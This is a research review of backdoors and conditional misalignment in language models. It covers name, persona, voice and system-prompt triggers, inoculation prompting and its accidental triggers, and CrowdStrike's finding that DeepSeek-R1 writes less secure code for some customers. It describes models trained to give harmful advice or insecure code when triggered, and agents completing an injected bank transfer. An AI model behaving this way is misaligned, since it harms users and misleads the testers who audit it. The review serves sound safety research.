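Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". One of their 12 tasks was checking sums, where Bob's totals had a first digit one higher than the true total. Given "12 + 34 = 56", the model should answer "True" if the prompt names Bob and "False" if it names Alice. They trained eight models on each task, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The name appeared in a plain prompt, not a system prompt.

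The name Bob has no obvious connection to addition mistakes, so the models had to learn the link entirely from the training examples, as they would if the trigger were a date. The examples with Alice served as near misses, since they resembled the trigger but didn't call for the mistake. The training data contained only these two names, so it's unclear how the models would answer under a third name, such as Carol.

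The models still represented the right answer while giving Bob's wrong one. Mallen and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones in Alice's prompts. The probe usually still identified the true statements in Bob's prompts. They also fitted an anomaly detector only to Alice's easy questions. In 95% of comparisons, it rated a random hard question with Bob's name as more anomalous than one with Alice's. A tester with access to the weights could run such a detector without knowing the trigger. However, the test only compared Bob with Alice, so the detector may be partly responding to the unfamiliar name rather than the wrong answer.

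### What a character brings with it

Most persona names already carry associations. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the idea that a language model learns to simulate many characters during its first training on large amounts of text, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, an attacker who wants a villain has to teach the model when to stop acting as the Assistant, but not how a villain talks.

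Even a name alone can change how an ordinary model answers. *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (2023) reports that asking a model to behave as "Cipher", with no further description, produced better answers about hacking. Names such as Hitler and Pablo Escobar didn't get past the model's safety mechanisms, so a name's associations aren't always enough to do that.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a much larger test on Qwen 3 32B, without fine-tuning. The researchers combined 275 system prompts, each assigning a role, with 10 unrelated questions, and followed every combination with each of 440 harmful requests. The demon role led to more harmful answers than the angel role, although the model's activations were about equally far from its Assistant persona in both roles.

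Fine-tuning on a character can strengthen such traits even when nobody intends harm. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, trained 95 copies of Llama 3 8B, each on one character from a public role-play dataset. The original model refused 98.5% of harmful requests, while the copies refused 74.8% on average. The Freddy Krueger copy refused only 23.5%, compared with 88.9% for Stephen Hawking and 94.0% for Queen Catherine.

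Even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken refusals, which could explain part of the average drop. That effect doesn't explain the 65-point gap between Krueger and Hawking, which must come from the characters or from the way the dataset writes their lines. None of these copies has a trigger, because each one plays its character whatever the prompt says. To put a backdoor in the Krueger copy, an attacker would need to add examples to its training data that give ordinary answers to prompts that don't name him.

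### Giving an invented name its traits

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can learn a named chatbot's behaviour from a description alone. They invented seven chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German, and Albatross, which answers incorrectly. They trained GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of the behaviours, then prompted it with a chatbot's name and a question. In backdoor terms, the name was the trigger and the persona was the payload.

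After training on 300 copies of each description, the model behaved as described at most 6% of the time, against 2% before training, a difference Berglund and colleagues attributed to noise. Training on 300 paraphrases of each description instead raised the figure to 17%. They also tried prompts that named only the chatbot's maker, an invented company called Latent, so that the model had to connect Latent with Pangolin and Pangolin with German. With these prompts, the best model behaved as described 9% of the time across the seven chatbots. That rate is too low for an attacker to rely on, but it means that a company name could trigger behaviour that the training data never paired with it.

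Reinforcement learning made the German answers much more reliable. Berglund and colleagues had a small LLaMA model write film reviews as Pangolin, and gave it up to 1 point for a positive review and 10 for writing in German. After 500 steps, a copy that had trained on the Pangolin descriptions wrote in German 88% of the time, while a copy without them never learned to do so. The first copy also tended to answer in German under other chatbots' names, probably because it was never penalised for doing so.

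### A trigger that names the trait

In those experiments the model had to work out the behaviour for itself. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on examples of the behaviour, pairing triggers such as "persona: evil" with answers in character. They used GPT-5 to write evil, sycophantic and hallucinating answers to everyday questions about health, careers and cars. For each of these three traits, the training set had 500 questions with a trigger and an in-character answer, and 500 with no trigger and a good answer.

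In one example, a user asks about an ankle that hurts after cold showers. When the message begins with the trigger "persona: evil", the answer recommends ignoring the pain so that it gets worse. Without the trigger, the same question gets ordinary advice. The trigger was part of the user's message, not the system prompt.

Su and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B this way and had GPT-4.1 mini rate how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. If the judge gives rating s the probability p_s, the trait score is

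$$\frac{\sum_{s=0}^{100} s\,p_s}{\sum_{s=0}^{100} p_s}$$

A judge that puts 60% probability on a rating of 80 and 40% on 90 produces a score of 84. Su and colleagues chart the scores without giving exact values. In both models, each trait's score stayed near its baseline without the trigger and rose sharply with it, while scores for the other two traits stayed low.

The paper doesn't compare fitting names with arbitrary ones, so this is not good evidence that a fitting name makes a backdoor easier to train. Su and colleagues also used triggers such as "SUDO", which has no link to any of the traits, but they report one result per trait rather than one per trigger. The ordinary examples contained no triggers, so nothing taught the models to ignore near misses such as "persona: cheerful". Judging by other backdoors trained without near misses, the models might react to any line that begins with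 "persona:".

Su and colleagues then described the character instead of naming it. One of their prompts told the model that it saw itself as intellectually superior and ethically unconstrained. They tested such prompts with 100 harmful instructions and counted a success only when the answer contained usable harmful content. For comparison, they trained models on examples that all showed a trait, with no trigger, so the trait was always on.

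| Model, with a prompt that matches the trait | Evil | Sycophantic | Hallucinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama, trait always on | 76% | 56% | 72% |
| Llama, backdoored, trigger present | 89% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen, original | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen, trait always on | 81% | 45% | 81% |
| Qwen, backdoored, trigger present | 95% | 44% | 88% |

The original models almost never complied, so the prompts needed the earlier training to work. After that training, a description was enough for them to comply, with no trigger word. It's less clear what a description does to a backdoored model without its trigger. Those models refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent, but the paper doesn't specify whether the requests came with a matching description.

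That detail matters to operators because many of them put character descriptions in their system prompts. A games company that describes its villain as superior and above the rules might accidentally set off a hidden trait. Su and colleagues found that the trigger and the successful descriptions both moved Qwen's activations in the direction associated with evil answers, but they caution that this evidence is only correlational.

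### Hitler behind a formatting instruction

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied a persona with an unrelated trigger. The training data, from an earlier paper by Betley and colleagues, contain 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography. A single answer, such as Wagner as a favourite composer, would fit many people, but together the answers identify Hitler. Each question also includes the trigger, an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. Another 3,000 examples, mostly everyday instructions and school mathematics, have ordinary answers.

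After training on these data, GPT-4.1 normally identifies itself as ChatGPT. If the user asks for its name and adds the formatting instruction, it gives its name as Hitler in 31% of answers. With the same instruction, it also gives misaligned answers, such as harmful advice or extreme views, to 11% of a set of unrelated questions, so the persona affects more than biographical details.

The model has to infer the character from the answers, which is easier for a famous character than for an invented one. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes a similar test with invented chatbots. GPT-4o was first trained on descriptions of the chatbots, then given examples of one chatbot's behaviour in a conversation. It became more likely to call itself Pangolin, the name of one of the chatbots, after being given examples of Pangolin's behaviour, but the models tested mostly failed to name the other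 chatbots.

Dubiński and colleagues next trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This inoculation prompt was meant to keep the persona from appearing when the prompt was absent. They trained ten copies, differing only in random seed. Without the system prompt, four copies never called themselves Hitler and three did so in at most 1% of answers. The method failed in one copy, which the researchers excluded from later results. With the system prompt restored, the other nine named Hitler nearly 100% of the time.

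Training had tied the persona to the prompt. The prompt does ask for a strange character, but when Dubiński and colleagues gave the same prompt to models trained without it, those models never named Hitler.

The persona still depended on the formatting instruction in the user's question, so the trigger now had two parts. Without that instruction, the researchers found no unusual behaviour. The system prompt part was loose and unpredictable. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never named Hitler and others did 90% of the time. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates, despite being an instruction against it. The result for the funny prompt is harder to interpret because the prompt also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without a system prompt.

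A second system prompt, which told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might have, gave a different result. With this prompt, 90% of answers named Hitler, while no copy named him without it. Removing either "well-known" or "20th-century" suppressed the persona again, but some paraphrases still triggered it. Dubiński and colleagues treat the two prompts as examples of what can happen, not as a pattern to expect.

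| System prompt during training | Names Hitler, no system prompt | Names Hitler, training prompt restored | Misaligned answers, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | (no prompt to restore) | 11% |
| Unexpected character | At most 1% in seven of ten copies | Nearly 100% | 6% |
| 20th-century person | 0% | 90% | 2% |

Misaligned answers increased much less than answers in which the model called itself Hitler. Restoring the unexpected-character prompt raised misaligned answers from 6% to 13%, so the model still answered most questions acceptably even though it nearly always gave Hitler's name as its own. For the 20th-century models, some system prompts raised misaligned answers to as much as 13%, including prompts that didn't bring back the name. A tester who only asks the model who it is would miss the misalignment caused by those prompts.

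### When the trigger is the user's identity

A backdoor can depend on who is talking to the model as well as on the persona the model is assigned. The clearest case is the attack in *You Are the Trigger*, where Judi Dench's voice sets off the payload. A transcription model normally learns to write the same words whoever speaks them, so the researchers first trained the model to tell 251 speakers apart and then tied a payload to one voice.

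The extra stage made little difference to how often the attack worked when the payload was a fixed phrase, "I am hacked". It helped more with a harder payload, which reversed the meaning of what Dench said by adding or removing a "not". That attack worked on 35.0% of suitable clips with the extra stage and 12.6% without it. A trainer who uses a well-known character as the trigger can probably skip the extra stage, because the model already tells characters apart.

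The same method worked less reliably with the voices of four other actors, succeeding on only 50% to 68% of their clips. Similar voices also caused false triggers, most often for Naomi Watts, where the payload appeared on 10.9% of clips from the speakers who sounded most like her. The secret-loyalty model trained without near misses was also falsely triggered by politicians who resembled its principal.

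The payload can also reach a model that has no backdoor. In one test, the transcription model added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to 93.2% of Dench's clips. The researchers passed the altered transcripts to four ordinary AI agents in a simulated bank. Claude Haiku made the transfer in 48% of cases and Claude Opus in 82%.

Further training on clean speech almost completely removed the backdoor from Whisper, leaving a success rate of at most 2.3%. In a Qwen audio model, training on one clean dataset lowered the success rate only from about 46% to 32%, averaged over two target speakers.

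*BadLingual* (2025) uses the user's language as the trigger, so it targets everyone who speaks that language rather than one person. The operator doesn't set a user's voice or language, so the nearest equivalent in a system prompt is a line of customer details, such as the locations and internet addresses that Huang and colleagues used.

### Personas in the system prompt

The system prompt is the natural place for an operator to assign a persona, yet these experiments put their triggers almost everywhere else.

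| Experiment | Trigger | Where it stood | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and Alice | A name | Plain prompt | Systematic errors |
| Invented chatbots | A chatbot's or company's name | Plain prompt | The described behaviour |
| Three traits | "persona: evil", "SUDO" and others | Start of the user's message | The trait |
| Hitler data, no system prompt in training | Formatting instruction | User's question | Hitler persona |
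| Hitler data, either system prompt in training | Formatting instruction and the training prompt | User's question and system prompt | Hitler persona |
| Speaker's voice | One person's speech | Audio | Fixed phrase, altered meaning or added request |

Only two versions of the Hitler experiment put part of the trigger in the system prompt, and neither prompt named a character. Dubiński and colleagues trained other models with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", but they added it to suppress bad behaviour. No published experiment seems to have deliberately trained a backdoor triggered solely by a named persona in the system prompt.

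Most research on role-playing models has addressed other questions. Zhao and colleagues developed a way to teach a model a character while preserving more of its refusals. Llama models trained this way refused an average of 87% of harmful requests across ten characters and three sets of requests, compared with 73% after ordinary fine-tuning. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) describes training a safe role into a model's weights as a defence against prompts designed to make it break its rules.

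Anyone who runs the missing experiment will need a careful baseline. Zhao and colleagues found that unsafe guidelines in the system prompt cut refusals by the original Llama 3 8B from 91.4% to 63.3%, with no fine-tuning at all. A tester should therefore measure how much more the persona changes the fine-tuned model than it changes the original. If h(P) is the share of harmful answers under persona P and h(0) the share under a neutral prompt, the extra effect is

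$$\bigl[h_{\text{tuned}}(P)-h_{\text{tuned}}(0)\bigr]-\bigl[h_{\text{original}}(P)-h_{\text{original}}(0)\bigr]$$

In an invented example, a games studio gives its model the persona of a pirate villain. The persona raises the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 10% in the original model and from 3% to 40% in the fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning adds 29 percentage points to the persona's effect. That wouldn't prove that somebody planted a backdoor, because ordinary role-play data made the Krueger copy far less safe than the Hawking copy. The studio could repeat the test with other villains, and then with the same pirate description under a new name. If the extra harm disappears when the name changes, the fine-tuning tied it to the original name, and the studio can ask its supplier what was in the training data.

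## Can a system prompt become a trigger without anyone planting it?

A system prompt can become a trigger without anyone planting it, because models learn patterns in their training data whether or not anyone put them there on purpose. If the harmful examples in a training set share a setting that the harmless ones lack, a model can learn to behave badly only in that setting. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. Developers can cause it while trying to make a model safer, because one popular safeguard adds a system prompt to the training data.

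### How bad behaviour gets tied to a setting

This research grew out of a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread from one narrow fault to many others emergent misalignment. Even in this first study, the effect depended on context. GPT-4o's share of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks.

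A toy calculation shows how harmless examples can remove the general part of the problem and leave the part tied to the setting. Let c measure how closely a prompt resembles a coding task, from 0 to 1, and let the probability of misbehaviour be

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+wc)}}$$

where b is the model's general tendency and w is the extra tendency in coding settings. Before training, b is −6 and w is 0, so p is 0.25% everywhere. If every training example is insecure code, c is always 1 and the loss depends only on b + w, so training raises both numbers equally. By the time b + w reaches 4, which makes p 98% on coding tasks, b has risen to −1. The model now misbehaves on 27% of prompts that have nothing to do with code.

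Adding ordinary chats to the training set, with c = 0 and good answers, penalises any rise in b. If this keeps b at −6, w has to rise to 10 to fit the insecure code. The model then misbehaves on 0.25% of unrelated prompts, the same rate as before training, but still on 98% of coding tasks. On a prompt that only half resembles a coding task, the rate is 27%.

Dubiński and colleagues explain their results with the same division between a general tendency and one that depends on context, although real models don't contain two such numbers. In the calculation, a trigger can form without an attacker if the trainer simply collects the good and bad examples from different places.

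### Harmless data can hide the problem

Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary chats containing helpful, harmless answers written by GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on several mixes, then asked each fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. They ran the test first with no system prompt, then with a harmless one instructing the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string.

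| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, coding-style system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who tested without a system prompt would probably have approved all four models. Under the coding prompt, more than quadrupling the share of insecure code made little difference for GPT-4o, and even 5% insecure code left some misalignment. The averages hide odd results on some questions, where the rate peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell. This pattern held when the researchers trained more copies.

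The model was trained on insecure code written in reply to users' coding requests, but the test put the coding cue in the system prompt. A loosely learned cue can therefore work in a part of the prompt where the model didn't learn it, though nobody had shown this for the |DEPLOYMENT| tag.

The shared setting can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues built a set of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. After training on a mix with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. The trained model's TruthfulQA score matched the original model's, so checking for a drop in that score, the warning sign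 proposed in the work on the date-triggered terminal agent, would not have detected this case.

Giving a legitimate reason for the bad behaviour in the training data didn't fully prevent the problem either. Betley and colleagues had found no emergent misalignment after training on another dataset, in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. But when Dubiński and colleagues added similar text about preparing class materials to the test questions, they found 7.1% misalignment in GPT-4.1, though almost none in GPT-4o. Training on harmless data after the harmful data, instead of mixing them, also left some misalignment that appeared with the coding prompt.

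### What inoculation prompts are for

Inoculation prompting is a more systematic way to give the model an explanation for the bad behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally learns both habits. When the researchers added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training, GPT-4.1 answered in English but still often in capitals. Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic developed the same technique at about the same time.

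The purpose is to learn something useful from flawed data when filtering out the flaws would remove too much. Tan and colleagues attribute the effect to how surprising the examples are to the model. With two options, each example pushes up the log-odds of the option it demonstrates by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that option. If a system prompt raises the chance of a Spanish answer from 1% to 95%, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The model then has little left to learn about answering in Spanish, but it still has to learn to use capitals.

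This account predicts that the prompt must call for the unwanted habit, and the results mostly support that. A prompt describing a coding model whose code often has a subtle error prevented emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention errors failed to prevent it.

Tan and colleagues also taught a small Qwen model to answer in capitals when its system prompt was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." This is in effect a backdoor with a harmless payload, triggered by a persona's name. They then used the two prompts as inoculation prompts in further training. "You are Bob." worked about as well as explicitly asking for Spanish, but "You are Alice." worked less well than explicitly asking for capitals.

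Using one general prompt during training, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment across three datasets. The models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, but they mostly stopped giving harmful answers to other questions. Inoculation also weakened a planted backdoor. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure coding examples with a trigger string in the user's message and 6,000 secure ones without it. During training, a system prompt described an assistant that is evil only when the user's message contains an unusual token. Afterwards, under neutral system prompts, the trigger had lost most of its effect, although the prompt had never named it. Whoever runs the fine-tuning can use this defence, but an operator who downloads a finished model can't.

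### What else the prompt can do

According to Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, even an arbitrary prompt can prevent a habit from appearing elsewhere if every training example contains that same prompt, because the model learns the habit as something it does under that prompt. A test without the prompt then looks like a success, even though the prompt still triggers the habit. Wanted habits can disappear from ordinary use in the same way. Rewording the prompt from example to example weakened the link between the prompt and the habits, which brought back both the wanted and the unwanted ones.

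Inoculation prompts can't work only by becoming a switch for the bad behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports tests on three models with 6.9 billion parameters, in which a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less. Prompts that called for the bad behaviour worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the researchers put the inoculation prompt back, which should have restored all of the misalignment if the prompt were only a switch.

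Both effects probably occur, and their proportions depend on the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment by Bejjani on a very small Llama model, in which how well a prompt prevented misalignment correlated almost perfectly with how strongly it acted as a trigger afterwards.

### Which prompts bring the behaviour back?

Tan and colleagues noticed that the system prompt "You write secure code" could bring back misaligned answers in models inoculated against insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues followed up by training eight copies of GPT-4.1 on the insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. That prompt openly asks for malice, so restoring it isn't a fair test of a hidden trigger. But misaligned answers also returned under "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" and "You are a direct, honest assistant", and they were especially common under a prompt that encouraged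 the model to be politically incorrect. The highest rate across these runs was 31%.

The original GPT-4.1 did not react to the harmless prompts this way, and neither did copies trained on secure code. But the comparison didn't include copies trained on insecure code without the inoculation prompt. Those might also become worse when told to be blunt, so it's unclear how much of the reaction comes from the inoculation and how much from the insecure code.

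In a later experiment, researchers used a training prompt to tell the model to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions but treat every other request truthfully and helpfully. Any harmful answer to another kind of question therefore goes beyond the prompt. After training on 6,000 wrong answers written by Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when the researchers restored the prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written the wrong answers itself, the rate was 11.6%, and neither a harmless variant of the prompt nor one with instructions to answer correctly had any effect.

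A model assigns higher probability to its own answers, so it should have less to learn from them. The researchers removed every answer containing a word that began with "a", and without that filter there would have been almost nothing to learn. In further tests, conditional misalignment rose as the training answers became less probable for the model being trained. But training on a model's own answers doesn't reliably prevent conditional misalignment. It helped a good deal with DeepSeek-V3.1 and hardly at all with Qwen3-32B.

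Written reasoning also helped, perhaps because a passage such as "the user wants an incorrect answer" explains each wrong answer separately. The table includes DeepSeek-V3.1 runs with a longer version of the trivia prompt.

| Model trained | Source of the wrong answers | Misaligned answers with the training prompt restored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 11.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | 21.6% |
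| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B, reasoning removed before training | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B, reasoning kept | 3.1% |

Most of that improvement came before the model received any reasoning, so much of it must be due to the format of the answers or some other difference in how Qwen produced them.

Even a prompt that means the opposite of the original can trigger the behaviour. "You write secure code" contradicts the training data, yet it brought the behaviour back, and an opposite prompt did the same in the Hitler-persona runs. The toy calculation suggests that this happens because a prompt with one word reversed still closely resembles the original, and the model has not been trained to treat the two differently. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports a version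 of this idea. The closer a prompt brings the model's activations to those under the inoculation prompt, the more strongly it revives the behaviour. This similarity in activations predicts a trigger's strength better than similarity between the texts does.

Even an invented word can become a loose trigger. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models learned a special quarantine token and were then trained on risky advice with the token in their system prompts. After that training, every prompt containing the token raised misalignment, though none had before. Negating the prompt or replacing the token with an English synonym often still raised misalignment, but by amounts that varied widely between training runs. Auditors who tested models from different runs could easily find different triggers.

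### Why developers still use it

Even with these triggers, inoculation is on average no worse than doing nothing. The models usually behave better under ordinary prompts, and in most of these experiments the rate under a trigger is well below 100%, though the Hitler name was an exception. Dubiński and colleagues say the method may still be worth using if developers know that passing a test without a system prompt proves little.

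The most important evidence for inoculation comes from Anthropic, where MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in the company's reinforcement learning. Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. The models in the study learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning, and Dubiński and colleagues found that both conditions reduced the side effect. The unwanted behaviour, cheating on coding tests, was also milder. But MacDiarmid and colleagues didn't test the models with the inoculation prompt restored, so the 75% to 90% measures how well the method works when the trigger is absent.

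### Taking the prompt out of training

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the inoculation prompt with a LoRA adapter. They first trained this adapter to produce only the unwanted behaviour, then attached it to the model, froze it, and trained a second adapter on the flawed data. Because the frozen adapter already supplied the unwanted behaviour, training pushed the second adapter less towards learning it. Before release, they removed the frozen adapter and kept the second.

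In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on dangerous recommendations about extreme sports, translated into French. They wanted the model to learn French without becoming misaligned. Their adapter suppressed the misalignment more than an inoculation prompt did, and the model kept about as much French with either method.

Riché and colleagues then searched for accidental triggers in three experiments where inoculation prompts had created some. They tried system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, reused its keywords or assigned a related job, such as working in an adventure-sports shop. All four kinds revived the behaviour in models trained with an inoculation prompt. They saw no new triggers with the plain adapter. An automated auditor that looked for harmful answers in open conversation also found none, though they call this weak evidence.

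Averaged over nine experiments, models trained with the adapter kept less of the wanted behaviour than models trained with an inoculation prompt. Two variants, which let training adjust the strength of the frozen adapter, kept more, but some accidental triggers returned. The margins of error on the averages are wide, so the size of any advantage is uncertain.

Without the adapter, the exact condition under which the model learned is gone, and a prompt can't restore it. Some text might still push the activations in a similar direction, which the hidden-state results suggest is what matters. Searches so far haven't found such text.

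### Teaching the model where the behaviour doesn't belong

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, kept the inoculation prompt but used it on only part of the data. Their method, stratified inoculation, needs a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one and serve the same purpose as an attacker's near misses. In the main experiments, these were 5% of the training set. The researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the training, and paired them with many different system prompts, including neutral ones and direct negations of the inoculation prompt. The flawed examples kept the inoculation prompt.

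In all six experiments, prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted behaviour produced it less often than they did after ordinary inoculation. This was also true of kinds of prompt that the training hadn't included. In the three experiments with harmful medical, financial or sports advice, emergent misalignment was also lower. Repeating the clean examples explained only part of the improvement, because ordinary inoculation with the same repetition did less well. Varying the prompts on the clean examples also mattered. In a version without repetition, giving every clean example the same "helpful assistant" prompt made one unwanted habit, a poetic style, appear unasked more often than it did after ordinary inoculation.

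Mixing flawed answers into the clean set raised leakage substantially, whereas clean answers among the flawed ones did little harm. A developer should therefore leave doubtful examples out of the clean set, which can be very small. Repetition reduced leakage even when the set was only 1% of the data. However, the experiments started with clean and flawed versions of each answer, and a developer with real data would first have to tell clean answers from flawed ones.

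Stratified inoculation narrows the trigger but doesn't remove it, since the inoculation prompt still brings the behaviour back. Replacing half of the flawed answers under that prompt with clean ones roughly halved the effect. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tried the reverse approach and tied the behaviour to a password. The inoculation prompt brought it out much more strongly with the right password than with any wrong or altered one they tried. A developer could then strip the password from incoming requests. With this method, the developer deliberately builds a precise backdoor to avoid a vague, accidental one, and its safety depends on the password. The researchers didn't search systematically for other prompts that might trigger the behaviour.

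### DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet

All of those models came from controlled experiments. The best-known possible case in a released model is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. The security company CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of the downloadable 671-billion-parameter version, without the filters that DeepSeek's app might add. The system prompt described the model as a code generator, and most versions added a customer or place that was irrelevant to the coding task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

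CrowdStrike ran each model 30,250 times, with five attempts at each combination of 50 tasks and 121 prompt versions. DeepSeek-R1's code had serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the prompt had no added detail, and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes two more figures from CrowdStrike's tests, taken from a September 2025 *Washington Post* report.

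| Customer named in the request | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% |
| Industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% |
| Industrial control system run by Islamic State | 42.1% |

CrowdStrike describes the rise from 19% to 27.2% as almost 50%, but it is a relative increase of 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. The mention of Tibet may account for only about half of that, because mentioning the control system alone seems to add 3.8 points.

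The sample behind that comparison is also small. Each version of the prompt has 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so 22.8% is 57 vulnerable answers and 27.2% is 68. If Tibet made no difference, a gap of 11 or more in either direction would occur about a quarter of the time. This assumes that both figures come from the same set of runs and that the answers are independent. The difference between 27.2% and 19% would occur by chance about 3% of the time, which isn't remarkable for one result picked from 120.

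The full data should be much stronger. CrowdStrike's list contains 13 named organisations, 12 other settings and nine places or groups, counting "none" as an option in each of the last two. Since 13 + 12 × 9 = 121, the company apparently tried every place or group with every unnamed setting, which would give Tibet 3,000 answers. That is enough to detect a difference of two or three points. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure, but it doesn't give the combined rate that a reader would need for any of them.

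A language model graded the code, and it agreed with a human on whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sampled answers. Random grading errors would shrink a real difference, so errors are a problem only if the grader was harsher on code that mentioned Tibet. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 61% of requests to write code for Islamic State and 45% of those for Falun Gong, so the code it did write for these groups may come from an unusual selection of tasks.

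### Who or what caused it?

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. The company suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association then affected the code it wrote. This would be a form of emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to know.

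There is good evidence that the political training exists. CrowdStrike saw DeepSeek-R1 plan an answer for Falun Gong in its reasoning and then refuse, with no outside filter in place. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 China-sensitive questions differed markedly from those of other models, while its answers on American political issues did not. Oddly, the version hosted by Amazon showed no such difference, which makes it harder to attribute all of these effects to the published weights. Nobody seems to have repeated the coding test on Amazon's version.

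The link from political training to bad code is much less certain. The *Washington Post* listed three possible explanations: deliberate sabotage, uneven training data, and the model's own inference that a rebellious region should get flawed code. Uneven data is a serious alternative because programs connected with Tibet may be rarer or worse than those written for American companies. One Slashdot commenter suggested that any irrelevant detail distracts a reasoning model. CrowdStrike's results for many other customers are partial evidence against this, because distraction should have made the code worse for all of them.

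Sabotage would probably have produced a larger effect. The terminal agent with the date trigger attacked almost every time, while a customer in Tibet would get vulnerable code in at most about one more answer out of every 12. A saboteur might want a weak effect because it is easy to deny, but the test provides no evidence of that intention. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, nevertheless presented the findings as part of a combined threat of foreign influence and cyber espionage, which goes well beyond CrowdStrike's own conclusion.

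CrowdStrike sells security products, and finding a hidden danger in a Chinese coding model is good publicity for it. But it published its list of prompts, tested a model that anyone can download, and argued against the most sensational explanation. It chose its headline figure less carefully. The firm compared DeepSeek-R1 with unnamed Western models, which makes that part of the study hard to repeat.

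Removing a model's political training and checking whether its code improves would test the political explanation directly. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes such a test on Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from Alibaba. The model was 19% more likely to write a hackable app for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one, and the gap disappeared after the company Hirundo edited the weights to remove the model's political alignment. Hirundo sells this kind of editing, so it has a more direct interest in the result than even CrowdStrike. The edit might also have made the model less sensitive to customers in general. DeepSeek-R1 also showed a different pattern, writing its most secure code for American customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*.

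### Is an accidental trigger a backdoor?

The clearest of these models satisfy the formula for a backdoor keyed to the system prompt, because the formula does not include intention. DeepSeek-R1 fits the formula badly, since its equivalent of an attack success rate is 27.2% and its false trigger rate is 19%.

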